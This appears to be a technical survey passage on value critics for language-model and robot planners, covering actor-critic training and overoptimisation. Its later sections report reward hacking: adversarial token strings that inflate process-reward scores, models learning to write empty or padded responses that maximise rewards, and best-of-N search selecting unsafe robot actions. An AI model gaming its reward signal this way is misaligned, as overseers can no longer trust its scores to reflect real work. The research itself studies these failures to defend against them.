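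Changing the hidden states gives better evidence about what the models use. Pushing them in the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how hidden states differ when the values of steps differ, for example when the same cell is blocked or free. Pushing the states along these differences had a more consistent effect, especially in later layers. When they used the readout to pick a step and the measured differences to steer the model towards it, grid success rose from 14% to 30%, from 58% to 64%, and from 59% to 68% for the three models. WebShop reward also rose for all three, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452.

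Some of the improvement in the grid may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known walls with the readout's top-ranked move. The steering also looks like a roundabout way to use a good critic. The readout ranked the best move first in at least about 98% of grid states, so a program that always made the top-ranked move would presumably have solved most of the maps.

### A signal for being on the right track

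In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a more general signal in Qwen3-8B. They started with 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a rule for editing paragraphs, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They compared the model's hidden states just before and just after the edited text satisfied the rule. They averaged the differences to get a direction, the value axis, which also worked for rules they hadn't used to construct it.

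The signal was higher when the model expressed confidence in its answers to competition mathematics problems, and it fell just before the model changed its approach. Pushing the hidden states up the axis made the model change its approach less often, and pushing them down had the opposite effect. The signal was also higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it.

In reinforcement-learning terms, this axis resembles V more than Q, because it concerns whether the present attempt will succeed, not which option to take next. When Jiang and colleagues tested this distinction, raising the signal on one of the options in a user's message did not make the model choose that option more often. A planner might therefore use the axis to decide when to reconsider, but not to choose between opening the cupboard and looking for a sponge.

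Training can also raise the signal for reasons unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, which raised the share of trials where the signal was highest on that word from 21% to 36%. When asked to use their preferred words as names in a program, the models wrote fewer comments, as they also did when pushed up the axis. A developer who used the signal as a critic would have to recheck it after every round of training.

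### What does this mean for external critics?

These results suggest that giving a planner good information about a step's value may not be enough. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) shows the same problem with values that the model writes out itself. In repeated choices between actions with uncertain rewards, Gemma 2 27B had to calculate a score for each action and take the one with the highest score. It got the scores roughly right but could still choose a different action. PNLC's planner may likewise have failed to act on its single score.

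A system can avoid this problem by applying the score itself, either carrying out the highest-scoring proposal or rejecting any that fall below a threshold. Words are more useful when none of the proposals is good and the planner has to write a new one. A system can also use both, guiding the revision with named outcomes or critiques and using a numerical critic's score to decide whether to accept it.

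Critics are still needed despite the hidden-state results, because Luo and colleagues' readout is itself a critic, and it needed labelled examples from each environment as an external one would. Its advantages are that it is small and reuses calculations the planner has already made. But it requires the planner's hidden states, so it rarely works with closed models. In WebShop, it covered only clicks, because the possible searches are too varied to list in advance.

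These results also do not show that planners use words better than numbers, since neither study of hidden states compared written feedback with numerical feedback. Luo and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters. Current planners are far stronger and may act on values more reliably.

The size of the gap in decisions also doesn't measure how much the gap hurts the outcome. A wrong turn in an open grid may waste two moves, while buying the wrong product ends the task. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents manage a shop's inventory for 26 weeks, addresses this by comparing each agent with a reference policy that receives the same weekly observations and calculates the probabilities exactly. Without such a reference, a planner that fails to use information it has can look the same as one that had too little information to choose well.

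## When is it worth training the planner itself on the critic's signal?

A critic that only selects or criticises proposals leaves the planner unchanged, so it has to run at every step. If the planner μ proposes opening the sink cupboard one time in ten, it will still propose it at that rate after the critic has scored that step highest a thousand times. Training the planner on the critic's scores can make the better step its usual proposal, but this requires access to the weights and many attempts.

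### One round of training

Researchers call the policy the actor, and they call methods that train it together with a critic actor-critic methods. In each round, the planner attempts some tasks and the critic estimates the advantage of every step. Training then makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the developer refits the critic to attempts by the new planner. The planner's weights move in this direction:

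∇J = E[ A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

J is the expected return, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes step a more likely in state s. A negative advantage reverses this change, making the step less likely. The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the step gets the same advantage.

In the kitchen, suppose the planner gives each step a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, as the last layer of a language model does. Averaged over many attempts, one round changes each raw score by the learning rate times the step's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 5, this gives:

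| Step | Old probability | Advantage | Change in raw score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.48 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.14 | 0.38 |
| "open the sink cupboard" | 0.10 | 0.39 | +0.20 | 0.14 |

Expected Q rises from 0.51 to 0.54. The cupboard has more than four times the advantage of "find a sponge" but gains only half as much probability, because the planner rarely tries it and so has few examples to learn from.

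Suppose the rounds continue and the planner's choices at later steps stay the same. After three rounds, V is 0.62, which is higher than the Q of "find a sponge". A refitted critic gives that step a negative advantage, and the step's probability falls from a peak of 0.48. The original critic would still give it an advantage of 0.09 and raise its probability. After five rounds, the planner opens the cupboard half the time and its expected Q is 0.72, compared with 0.68 for a perfect selector choosing among four of μ's proposals.

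The usual way to train a planner on a critic's signal is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each round of training can change an action's probability. GLAM, an early example from 2023, used PPO to train a language model while it acted in a text version of the BabyAI grid world. The model chose from a short list of possible actions, which an agent that writes its own questions or search queries doesn't have.

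### A critic for utterances and a policy for tokens

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains the critic and the planner at different scales. The critic scores a whole utterance, such as a question or a search query, while the planner chooses the tokens within it. The critic learns by temporal differences from all stored attempts, including those of older versions of the planner. To estimate V for the current planner, ArCHer samples new utterances from that planner and averages their Q-values.

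The planner then trains against the critic. It writes an utterance, receives the critic's advantage as a reward at the end, and updates how it chooses tokens. This step doesn't use the environment, so the planner can train on many utterances without sending any to a website.

Advantages are also easier to estimate when the critic scores utterances instead of tokens. Zhou and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the error in the advantages is γ√L times larger for a critic that scores tokens, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With L = 64 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 7.6 times larger.

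In the game Twenty Questions, where each question subtracts one point from the return, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring the average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Part of this gap exists because PPO discards its attempts after each update, whereas ArCHer reuses them. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer did better than GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt, though both models are tiny or obsolete by current standards.

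ArCHer's experiments also compare training the planner with selecting among its samples. An earlier method, CHAI, samples five utterances from a frozen planner and uses the one its critic scores highest. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse, and it took about four times as long to run. Zhou and colleagues suspect that re-ranking a frozen planner's samples leaves little room to improve.

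Training can also fail much more badly than selection. When Zhou and colleagues used only recorded conversations, advantage-weighted regression averaged a return of −14.1 on Twenty Questions, slightly better than the −15.4 from imitating the best tenth of the recordings. Using an unconstrained policy gradient instead gave −20, the score for never guessing the word.

### Why did most developers drop the critic?

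Most current training of language models uses no critic. The best-known alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the planner attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, every step in it gets the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of two attempts, the robot opens the sink cupboard and picks up the sponge both times. It then wipes the floor in one attempt and succeeds, but wipes the counter in the other and fails. The rewards are 1 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The table uses made-up values to compare GRPO's credit with the change in a good critic's value estimate after each step.

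| Step | Change in the critic's value | GRPO, successful attempt | GRPO, failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open the sink cupboard" | +0.39 | +1 | −1 |
| "pick up the sponge" | +0.05 | +1 | −1 |
| "wipe the floor" | +0.05 | +1 | |
| "wipe the counter" | −0.95 | | −1 |

In the failed attempt, GRPO penalizes opening the cupboard as much as wiping the counter. Both attempts opened the cupboard, so the credit for that step cancels across the group, as it does for the other shared step, and the planner gets a net training signal only for the last step. The critic credits opening the cupboard even in the failed attempt, because that step raised its value estimate from only 0.51.

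A larger group would include attempts that left the cupboard closed, and over enough groups the credit would average out to be roughly correct. The problem with uniform credit is therefore mostly noise, which gets worse as attempts get longer because more irrelevant steps share each result and fewer steps recur in exactly the same form. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the planner succeeds 2% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups of eight.

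Yang and colleagues give two reasons why GRPO nevertheless became the default. A language model can usually start again from the same prompt, so a developer can replace the critic's estimate with more samples. The critic is also typically another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. The memory problem applies to planners too, but the argument for resampling is weaker because some situations are hard to recreate. A developer can easily reset a simulated shop eight times, but testing a robot on the same spilled drink in a real kitchen would mean recreating the spill for each of the eight attempts.

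One way to get finer credit without a critic is GiGPO, which Yang and colleagues describe. It finds environment states that different attempts reached and compares what each attempt did next. If four attempts reached the closed cupboard and two opened it, comparing their results with those of the other two shows whether opening it helped. This suits web pages and text games, where states often repeat, better than it suits camera images.

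### What would make a critic worth its cost?

Three papers from 2026 argue that critics have performed poorly partly because they had too little computation or information. Their evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, so it supports developing better critics more than it shows how well such critics would train a web or robot planner.

An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number in one pass. When Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of model to a fixed planner in *Bringing Value Models Back*, critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had about the same error, and results varied a lot between runs. Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the planner's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which planner will finish it.

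Information about the planner matters even for a strong critic, because a model that judges mathematics well doesn't necessarily predict well whether a particular planner will reach the answer. GPT-5's predictions of the planner's success had a root-mean-square error of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter critic given the same prompt but trained on the planner's results.

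The trained critic was also better at ranking continuations, though it still usually missed the best one. Given eight options, it identified the best 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

The effect on the planner was small. After training, its average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two competition sets, and on a third GenAC did slightly worse than GRPO. Each round of GenAC took about 2.1 times as much computing as a round of PPO. Shan and colleagues report that GenAC needed fewer rounds and was still improving when the ordinary critic had levelled off, but they leave the best use of a fixed computing budget to future work.

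*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic information that the planner doesn't have, such as the correct answer. In the kitchen, the critic might know where the sponge is. The critic is used only in training, and the planner still has to act without the answer. If the sponge is in the cupboard in 70% of kitchens, opening the cupboard gets credit in those kitchens and blame in the rest, so the planner learns to act on how likely the sponge is to be there.

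The information given to the critic must not depend on the step it is scoring. The critic can use the sponge's starting location and the results of separate attempts, but not the rest of the same attempt. A critic given that attempt's result would predict it exactly, so the advantage (the result minus the prediction) would be zero for every step.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter planners on logic puzzles, on predicting what programs do, and on Sudoku with one cell filled in per turn. The informed critic beat both the ordinary critic and the group average in every comparison, with two or three runs of each. The largest improvement was on Sudoku, the task closest to agent planning because it takes many turns. On Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move, and it did worse than no critic. For predicting programs, the informed critic read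 the planner's other attempts instead of the answer, so this approach can work without a known solution.

They also propose a cautious way to add a critic to GRPO, called TETHER, which subtracts a mixture of two predictions from each result:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average result of the other attempts + ρ × critic's estimate

The weight ρ starts at 0 and rises only if the critic helps predict results. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four test tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku. The critics used extra processors that the group-average method didn't need, and the comparisons don't adjust for this.

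In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the critic up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, with their results. These attempts show what a correct answer looks like and which mistakes this planner tends to make. The critic's error was less than half that of a critic without them, in the early, middle and late parts of a solution.

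They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 attempts. As before, λ sets how much the final result counts. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is just the change in the critic's estimate.

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| GRPO | 19.0% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% |
| PPO with the in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% |
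| PPO with the in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.3% |

The better critic helped only when training relied on it completely, and relying completely on an ordinary critic was worse than using GRPO. A developer who tested a new critic only at a high λ might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

The ten-point lead over GRPO is less impressive than it looks because the critic had already learned from a large set of recorded attempts that GRPO did not use. The 1,024 training attempts also came from groups of attempts at the same problems. If each group had 32 attempts, the critic drew on about 33,000 attempts to score 1,024. Manvi and colleagues present this as a test of rapid adaptation. They computed the critic's scores once and never updated them, so the test covers a single round of improvement and doesn't show that the critic would stay accurate as the planner changed.

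For planning agents, Choudhury's training on ALFWorld and the customer-service results of Natural Language Actor-Critic are more direct evidence. Choudhury refitted an ordinary critic in each round, and the planner kept improving. Reading other attempts might help a planning critic even more than a mathematical one, since the critic could learn where an object such as a sponge was, but only if those attempts took place in the same kitchen.

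### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The most practical demonstration of the loop comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model, a single network that reads camera images and an instruction, writes the next sub-task in words, and outputs motor commands. Their method, RECAP, repeats the following round:

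1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether it succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A critic learns from all the attempts so far to predict how long the task will take to finish, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The system labels each action according to whether its estimated advantage is above a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label.
4. The model trains on every action, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input.

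In use, the model always receives the positive label. With exact advantages and a threshold of zero, it would make the same choices as a model trained only on steps with positive advantage. Unlike that model, it also learns from the bad actions during training.

Training on the robot's own attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. Corrections can't explain all of the benefit, because on a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% after the robot learned from two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections. Advantage-weighted regression and PPO did much worse on the same task with the same data. PPO may have been at a disadvantage, because it normally learns from fresh attempts and needed tight limits to remain stable on old ones.

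Each round of training on box assembly used 600 attempts without intervention and 360 with it. At up to ten minutes each, the attempts took as much as 160 hours of robot time per round, and people also had to judge the results and reset the scene. Successes per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second, so a developer who stopped after the first would have concluded that the method didn't work.

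RECAP doesn't train the planner in the sense used here. The advantage label comes after the sub-task and before the motor commands, so it affects how the robot picks up a cup but not its decision to pick it up. Putting the label before the sub-task seems a natural extension, but Amin and colleagues didn't test it.

*PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to give extra credit to decisions within a stream of motor commands, such as when to grasp or release an object. The method searches attempts with good outcomes for sudden changes of movement, then estimates how much worse the result would have been if the robot had acted slightly differently at that moment. It adds a bonus for the most important actions to GRPO's usual credit and uses no learned critic.

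On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 96%, compared with 91% for the best of the other models listed. It is hard to tell how much the bonus contributed. Removing it should leave ordinary GRPO, but the results for that version, which average 76%, exactly match those of OpenVLA, a model without this training, on all four task groups. Another GRPO-based method in the same comparison scored 81%. The bonus also can't be negative, so it can reward a good grasp but can't single out the bad grasp that ruined an attempt.

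### Training or scoring?

| | Training the planner | Scoring its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs the weights, or a provider that will train them | Needs only the proposals |
| Data | Fresh attempts after each round | Enough attempts to fit one critic, or none if a general-purpose model does the scoring |
| Cost per decision | Same as before | Extra proposals, plus a score for each |
| What it can improve | Can turn a rare step into the usual one | Can only choose among steps the planner proposes |
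| Reversibility | The developer has to restore older weights | The developer can switch the critic off |

For a closed model, the first row often decides the question. Otherwise, the choice depends largely on how often the agent will do the task. Suppose that training uses as much computing as 60,000 ordinary attempts, and that choosing among four proposals makes each attempt use four times as much computing. Selection then adds the computing of three ordinary attempts to each one, so training uses less computing overall after 20,000 attempts. A warehouse robot or a customer-service agent could reach that number, but someone's personal assistant probably wouldn't.

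Training the planner has less predictable side effects than using the critic to filter its steps. A critic for kitchen tasks does nothing when the planner is writing an email, but new weights affect every task. A developer can fine-tune a separate copy for each task, as Amin and colleagues did, but then has to maintain all of them. It is also much easier to raise a threshold that lets bad steps through than to remove one bad behavior from the weights without losing the good ones.

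The two approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues trained tool-using agents on their critic's scores, and the agents still benefited from choosing among several candidates. Scoring is a sensible place to start, since the critic and its recorded attempts can be reused for training. If the critic consistently scores the same kind of step highest and the agent succeeds more often as a result, it is probably worth training the planner to produce that kind of step. If the critic's choices don't improve results, training on them would only build the critic's mistakes into the planner.

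## Why can more optimisation against a critic make plans worse?

A critic's mistakes matter more the harder a system searches for high scores. Suppose the reward is exactly what the developer wants and only the critic's estimate of future reward is wrong. The system might choose among proposals, revise them until one passes a threshold, or train the planner on the scores. In each case, it favours steps that score high, either because they are good or because the critic overrates them.

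### How selection finds errors

Suppose a planner proposes 15 different steps, all exactly as good as its average choice, so every true advantage is 0. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 15 normal draws is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 0.17. Each step has a 16% chance of passing a threshold of 0.1, so the chance that at least one of the 15 passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or about 93%. ReAd allowed its planner up to 15 rounds of re-planning on most tasks. With a critic this noisy, such a loop would nearly always accept a step as an improvement even though every step was only as good as the planner's average choice.

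These numbers change if the errors are correlated. For instance, if the critic misjudges the value of the state, every advantage in that state is off by the same amount. When this shared error accounts for half the variance, the best score averages 0.12, and the chance that at least one step passes falls to about 61%. When all the error is shared, the 15 steps pass or fail together, and that chance falls to 16%.

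Repeated proposals have a similar effect. If the 15 proposals are three different steps proposed five times each, and the critic always gives the same step the same score, there are only three independent errors. The best score then averages 0.08 and has a 40% chance of passing. A language model acting as the critic may score the same step differently each time, so that every repetition gives a bad step another chance to pass.

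Real steps also differ in quality, so a high score usually contains some truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. If a score is the true value plus independent normal noise, and true values are normally distributed too, the real part of a high score's lead over the average is:

real share = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

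If true advantages and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 15 proposed steps has an average score of about 0.25 and an average true advantage of about 0.12. The critic overestimates that step's advantage by a factor of about two, but the plan still improves and extra proposals continue to help, so this kind of noise can't explain why a plan would get worse.

### When a higher score means a worse step

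Plans get worse when the critic's largest errors are concentrated on bad steps. Suppose that μ now and then proposes pulling a sponge out from under a stack of glasses, which breaks the glasses and has a Q of 0. The step resembles picking a sponge up from the counter, so the critic scores it 0.95. Suppose also that μ proposes it 1% of the time, "pick up the sponge" 59% of the time and the other two steps as often as before, and that the critic scores those three perfectly. If the system always takes the highest-scoring proposal, the averages are:

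| Proposals | Score of the chosen step | True Q of the chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

At first, the extra proposals mostly help the planner find the cupboard, but later they mostly help it find the glasses. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would keep adding proposals.

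An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the critic's error averages less than 0.01 over μ's own proposals. But the error is 0.95 on the one step that a thorough search is almost certain to choose.

### Why the new planner reaches unfamiliar states

The same thing happens with states. Out of 200 recorded attempts by μ, about 20 begin by opening the cupboard. Suppose an improved planner opens the cupboard and then takes a step that μ takes one time in ten. About two recordings contain both steps, and probably none contains a third such step. The improved planner may take this path in every attempt, relying on scores that the critic has extrapolated from other situations.

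Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a general feature of training language models against a learned score. No dataset can come close to covering all possible texts, and training moves the policy's outputs further and further from the texts the score was fitted to. They suggest this also helps explain why small changes in wording can change a score substantially.

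Bootstrapping can spread an overestimate back to earlier steps, because the target for each step includes the critic's estimate for the next state. Suppose the critic overrates one state by 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If each step leads to the next with certainty, the critic learns to overrate the step before that state by 0.45, the one before that by 0.41, and the one before that by 0.36. An early step can therefore look good because the critic overrated a state much later in the plan.

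How far the error spreads depends on the target. If μ takes the overrated path one time in ten, a target that averages over μ's choices cuts the error to a tenth at every branch. A target that uses the highest-scoring next step passes on nearly all of the error, since the overrated step is likely to score highest. Taking the maximum also adds new error. With 15 equally good steps in every state and the independent errors from the first example, each stage adds 0.17. Without a discount, four stages add up to 0.69, enough to make a poor plan look almost certain to succeed.

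Targets based on observed returns don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses such targets, so the problem is probably uncommon there. It is more relevant to the critics in AgentPRM, ArCHer and PNLC, which all bootstrap.

### The first measured curves

Overoptimisation occurs when a learned score keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models.

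They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score changed by approximately:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty on divergence from earlier sections). For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly with the number of samples. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the benefit peaked at four samples, it would be gone by about 34. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to N = 60,000.

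More data and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The more capable model therefore didn't exploit the reward model any faster, which is mildly reassuring for developers of planners.

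Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation adds nothing and risks doing harm. Ignoring constants, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

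Their experiments used up to 8,192 answers per prompt and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square-root formula fitted the peak scores well, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992). That model's results therefore mainly rule out faster growth, such as gains proportional to M or its square root. Both this work and Gao and colleagues' concern single answers, where one choice does not change which states come next.

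### Near-perfect scores for wrong reasoning

Process reward models score individual steps, so they are closer to a planning critic. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available process reward models for mathematical reasoning from two families, Qwen and Skywork. They used three kinds of test, each putting more pressure on the models than the last.

In the first, they edited existing solutions and measured the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1:

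| Edit | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing hardly changed the scores, as one would hope. The other edits should all have caused large drops, but a solution to a completely different question lost at most a third of a point on average. The paper says Skywork reliably penalises these mismatches, which is hard to reconcile with its average drop of 0.20.

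In the second test, an optimiser searched for meaningless sequences of tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. This mostly failed on the two larger models. On new problems, the larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Each average covers just eight solutions.

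The third test is the most relevant to training a planner. Tiwari and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With scores from the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With scores from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%, because the language model had learned to write only one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen was trained to find the first error, and there was no error in that sentence. Qwen was vulnerable here even though it had resisted the search for tokens.

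To find out what the Skywork-trained model had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since few answers were right. A model this small would struggle with AIME under any reward, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence of the danger than the empty solutions are.

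### Do agents show the same pattern?

The closest measurements on acting agents come from robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the predicted positions of objects, and compared its scores with those of an accurate copy.

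With the accurate simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, safe completion rose only to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. More search still helped on average over 60 tasks, but the simulator errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

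More search made results worse on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, it succeeded in five of ten runs with five candidate actions, but in only one of ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates provide better evidence. They excluded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the best of the rest. This selected an unsafe action 95 times when they used the first five candidates and 161 times when they used all 75. A safety filter can't catch these actions if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

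Experiments with learned critics conflict on whether scoring more candidates helps. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), the critic's predicted advantage for the chosen robot action rose steadily with the number of candidates, but actual success collapsed on all four sets of tasks. The same critic worked well when limited to small corrections to the robot's usual movements, which supports the explanation that a wide search finds rare actions the critic never learned to judge. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that success on four tasks generally rose with the number of candidates, and average success was highest at 32, the largest number tested. Better coverage in the second critic's data could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different robot models and tasks.

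These robots were all choosing movements, and nobody seems to have published comparable curves for the high-level steps of a language-model planner. The closest result is from Choudhury's household planner, whose critic's score rose while success fell, but that was one training run. Measuring a curve would be straightforward in a text-based simulator. A researcher could vary the number of proposals from one to several hundred, then continue the plan from each chosen step and record how often it succeeds.

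### Why does adding up step scores reward padding?

Some errors come from how a training method combines individually reasonable scores. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If a process reward model gives 0.9 to every sensible-looking step and the developer uses these scores as rewards, a plan can get a higher total by being longer. A robot could look at the counter six more times and gain 5.4 points without getting closer to the sponge.

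Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found this problem when training models on mathematics. Their process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned or discussed the solution, and adding the scores taught the language model to discuss problems without solving them. They replaced the sum with the lowest score from the present step onwards. Steps after the weakest one get no credit. For a plan whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the two rules give:

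| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Weakest-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Six extra steps at 0.9 would raise the first sum to 8.0 but leave the weakest-step credit at 0.2.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With weakest-step credit, the best version of the model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on correct answers alone. Reward hacking still began at step 270, when the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process score rose.

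Using the lowest step score as the reward still has a weakness, which is almost the reverse of padding. An extra step can easily lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is very short. Cheng and colleagues' model eventually learned to write "Thank you" or nothing. Tiwari and colleagues used the same reward in their Qwen experiment, and that model ended up writing one harmless sentence.

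Weakest-step credit suits a proof, where one wrong line ruins the result. It seems less suitable for a web agent that can undo a bad click, because the click would still set the score for the whole attempt even after the agent undoes it. If the scores are values, it is better to reward the change in value at each step. These changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so extra steps that leave the value unchanged don't increase the total reward.

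### Collapse into repeated patterns

Training over many turns can also go wrong when the reward is exact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on games and a shopping site, using rewards from the environment. In several games, performance improved and then collapsed. Early attempts contained varied reasoning, but later ones repeated the same phrases with little regard for the situation. The models learned from their own attempts, so a phrase that happened to appear in successful ones became more common and then appeared in even more of the next round's data. The paper calls this the Echo Trap.

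PPO, which uses a critic, collapsed later than critic-free GRPO in two of the games, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, probably because random slips made the values hard to estimate. In one FrozenLake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task shrank sharply at step 40, an early sign of the collapse in average reward at step 90. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks with the widest spread. Keeping 75% of tasks delayed the collapse in FrozenLake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run.

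*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is harder to notice. Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are for one input. But a model can pick at random among several stock pieces of reasoning, which keeps its entropy high even though it ignores the task. A better test is whether the model's own probabilities identify the task that a piece of reasoning was written for. If the reasoning ignored the task, this test would pick the right one out of 64 only 1.6% of the time. A score based on this idea correlated with success at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

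They trace the problem to tasks on which every attempt gets about the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the training update comes mostly from the terms that keep the model close to μ or keep its output varied, which push the model the same way on every task. Filtering out these tasks raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and by an average of 6.9 percentage points over four environments. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%. But filtering stopped helping when at least 80% of moves in FrozenLake were random, because a wide spread of rewards then mostly reflected luck.

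### What does each defence protect against?

The defences against a faulty critic address different failures, and most of them give up some real improvement in return.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic scores | Large errors on unfamiliar steps | Rejects some good steps |
| Several critics | Errors that differ between critics | More training and scoring |
| Staying close to μ | Rare, overrated steps and unfamiliar states | Smaller gains when the critic is right |
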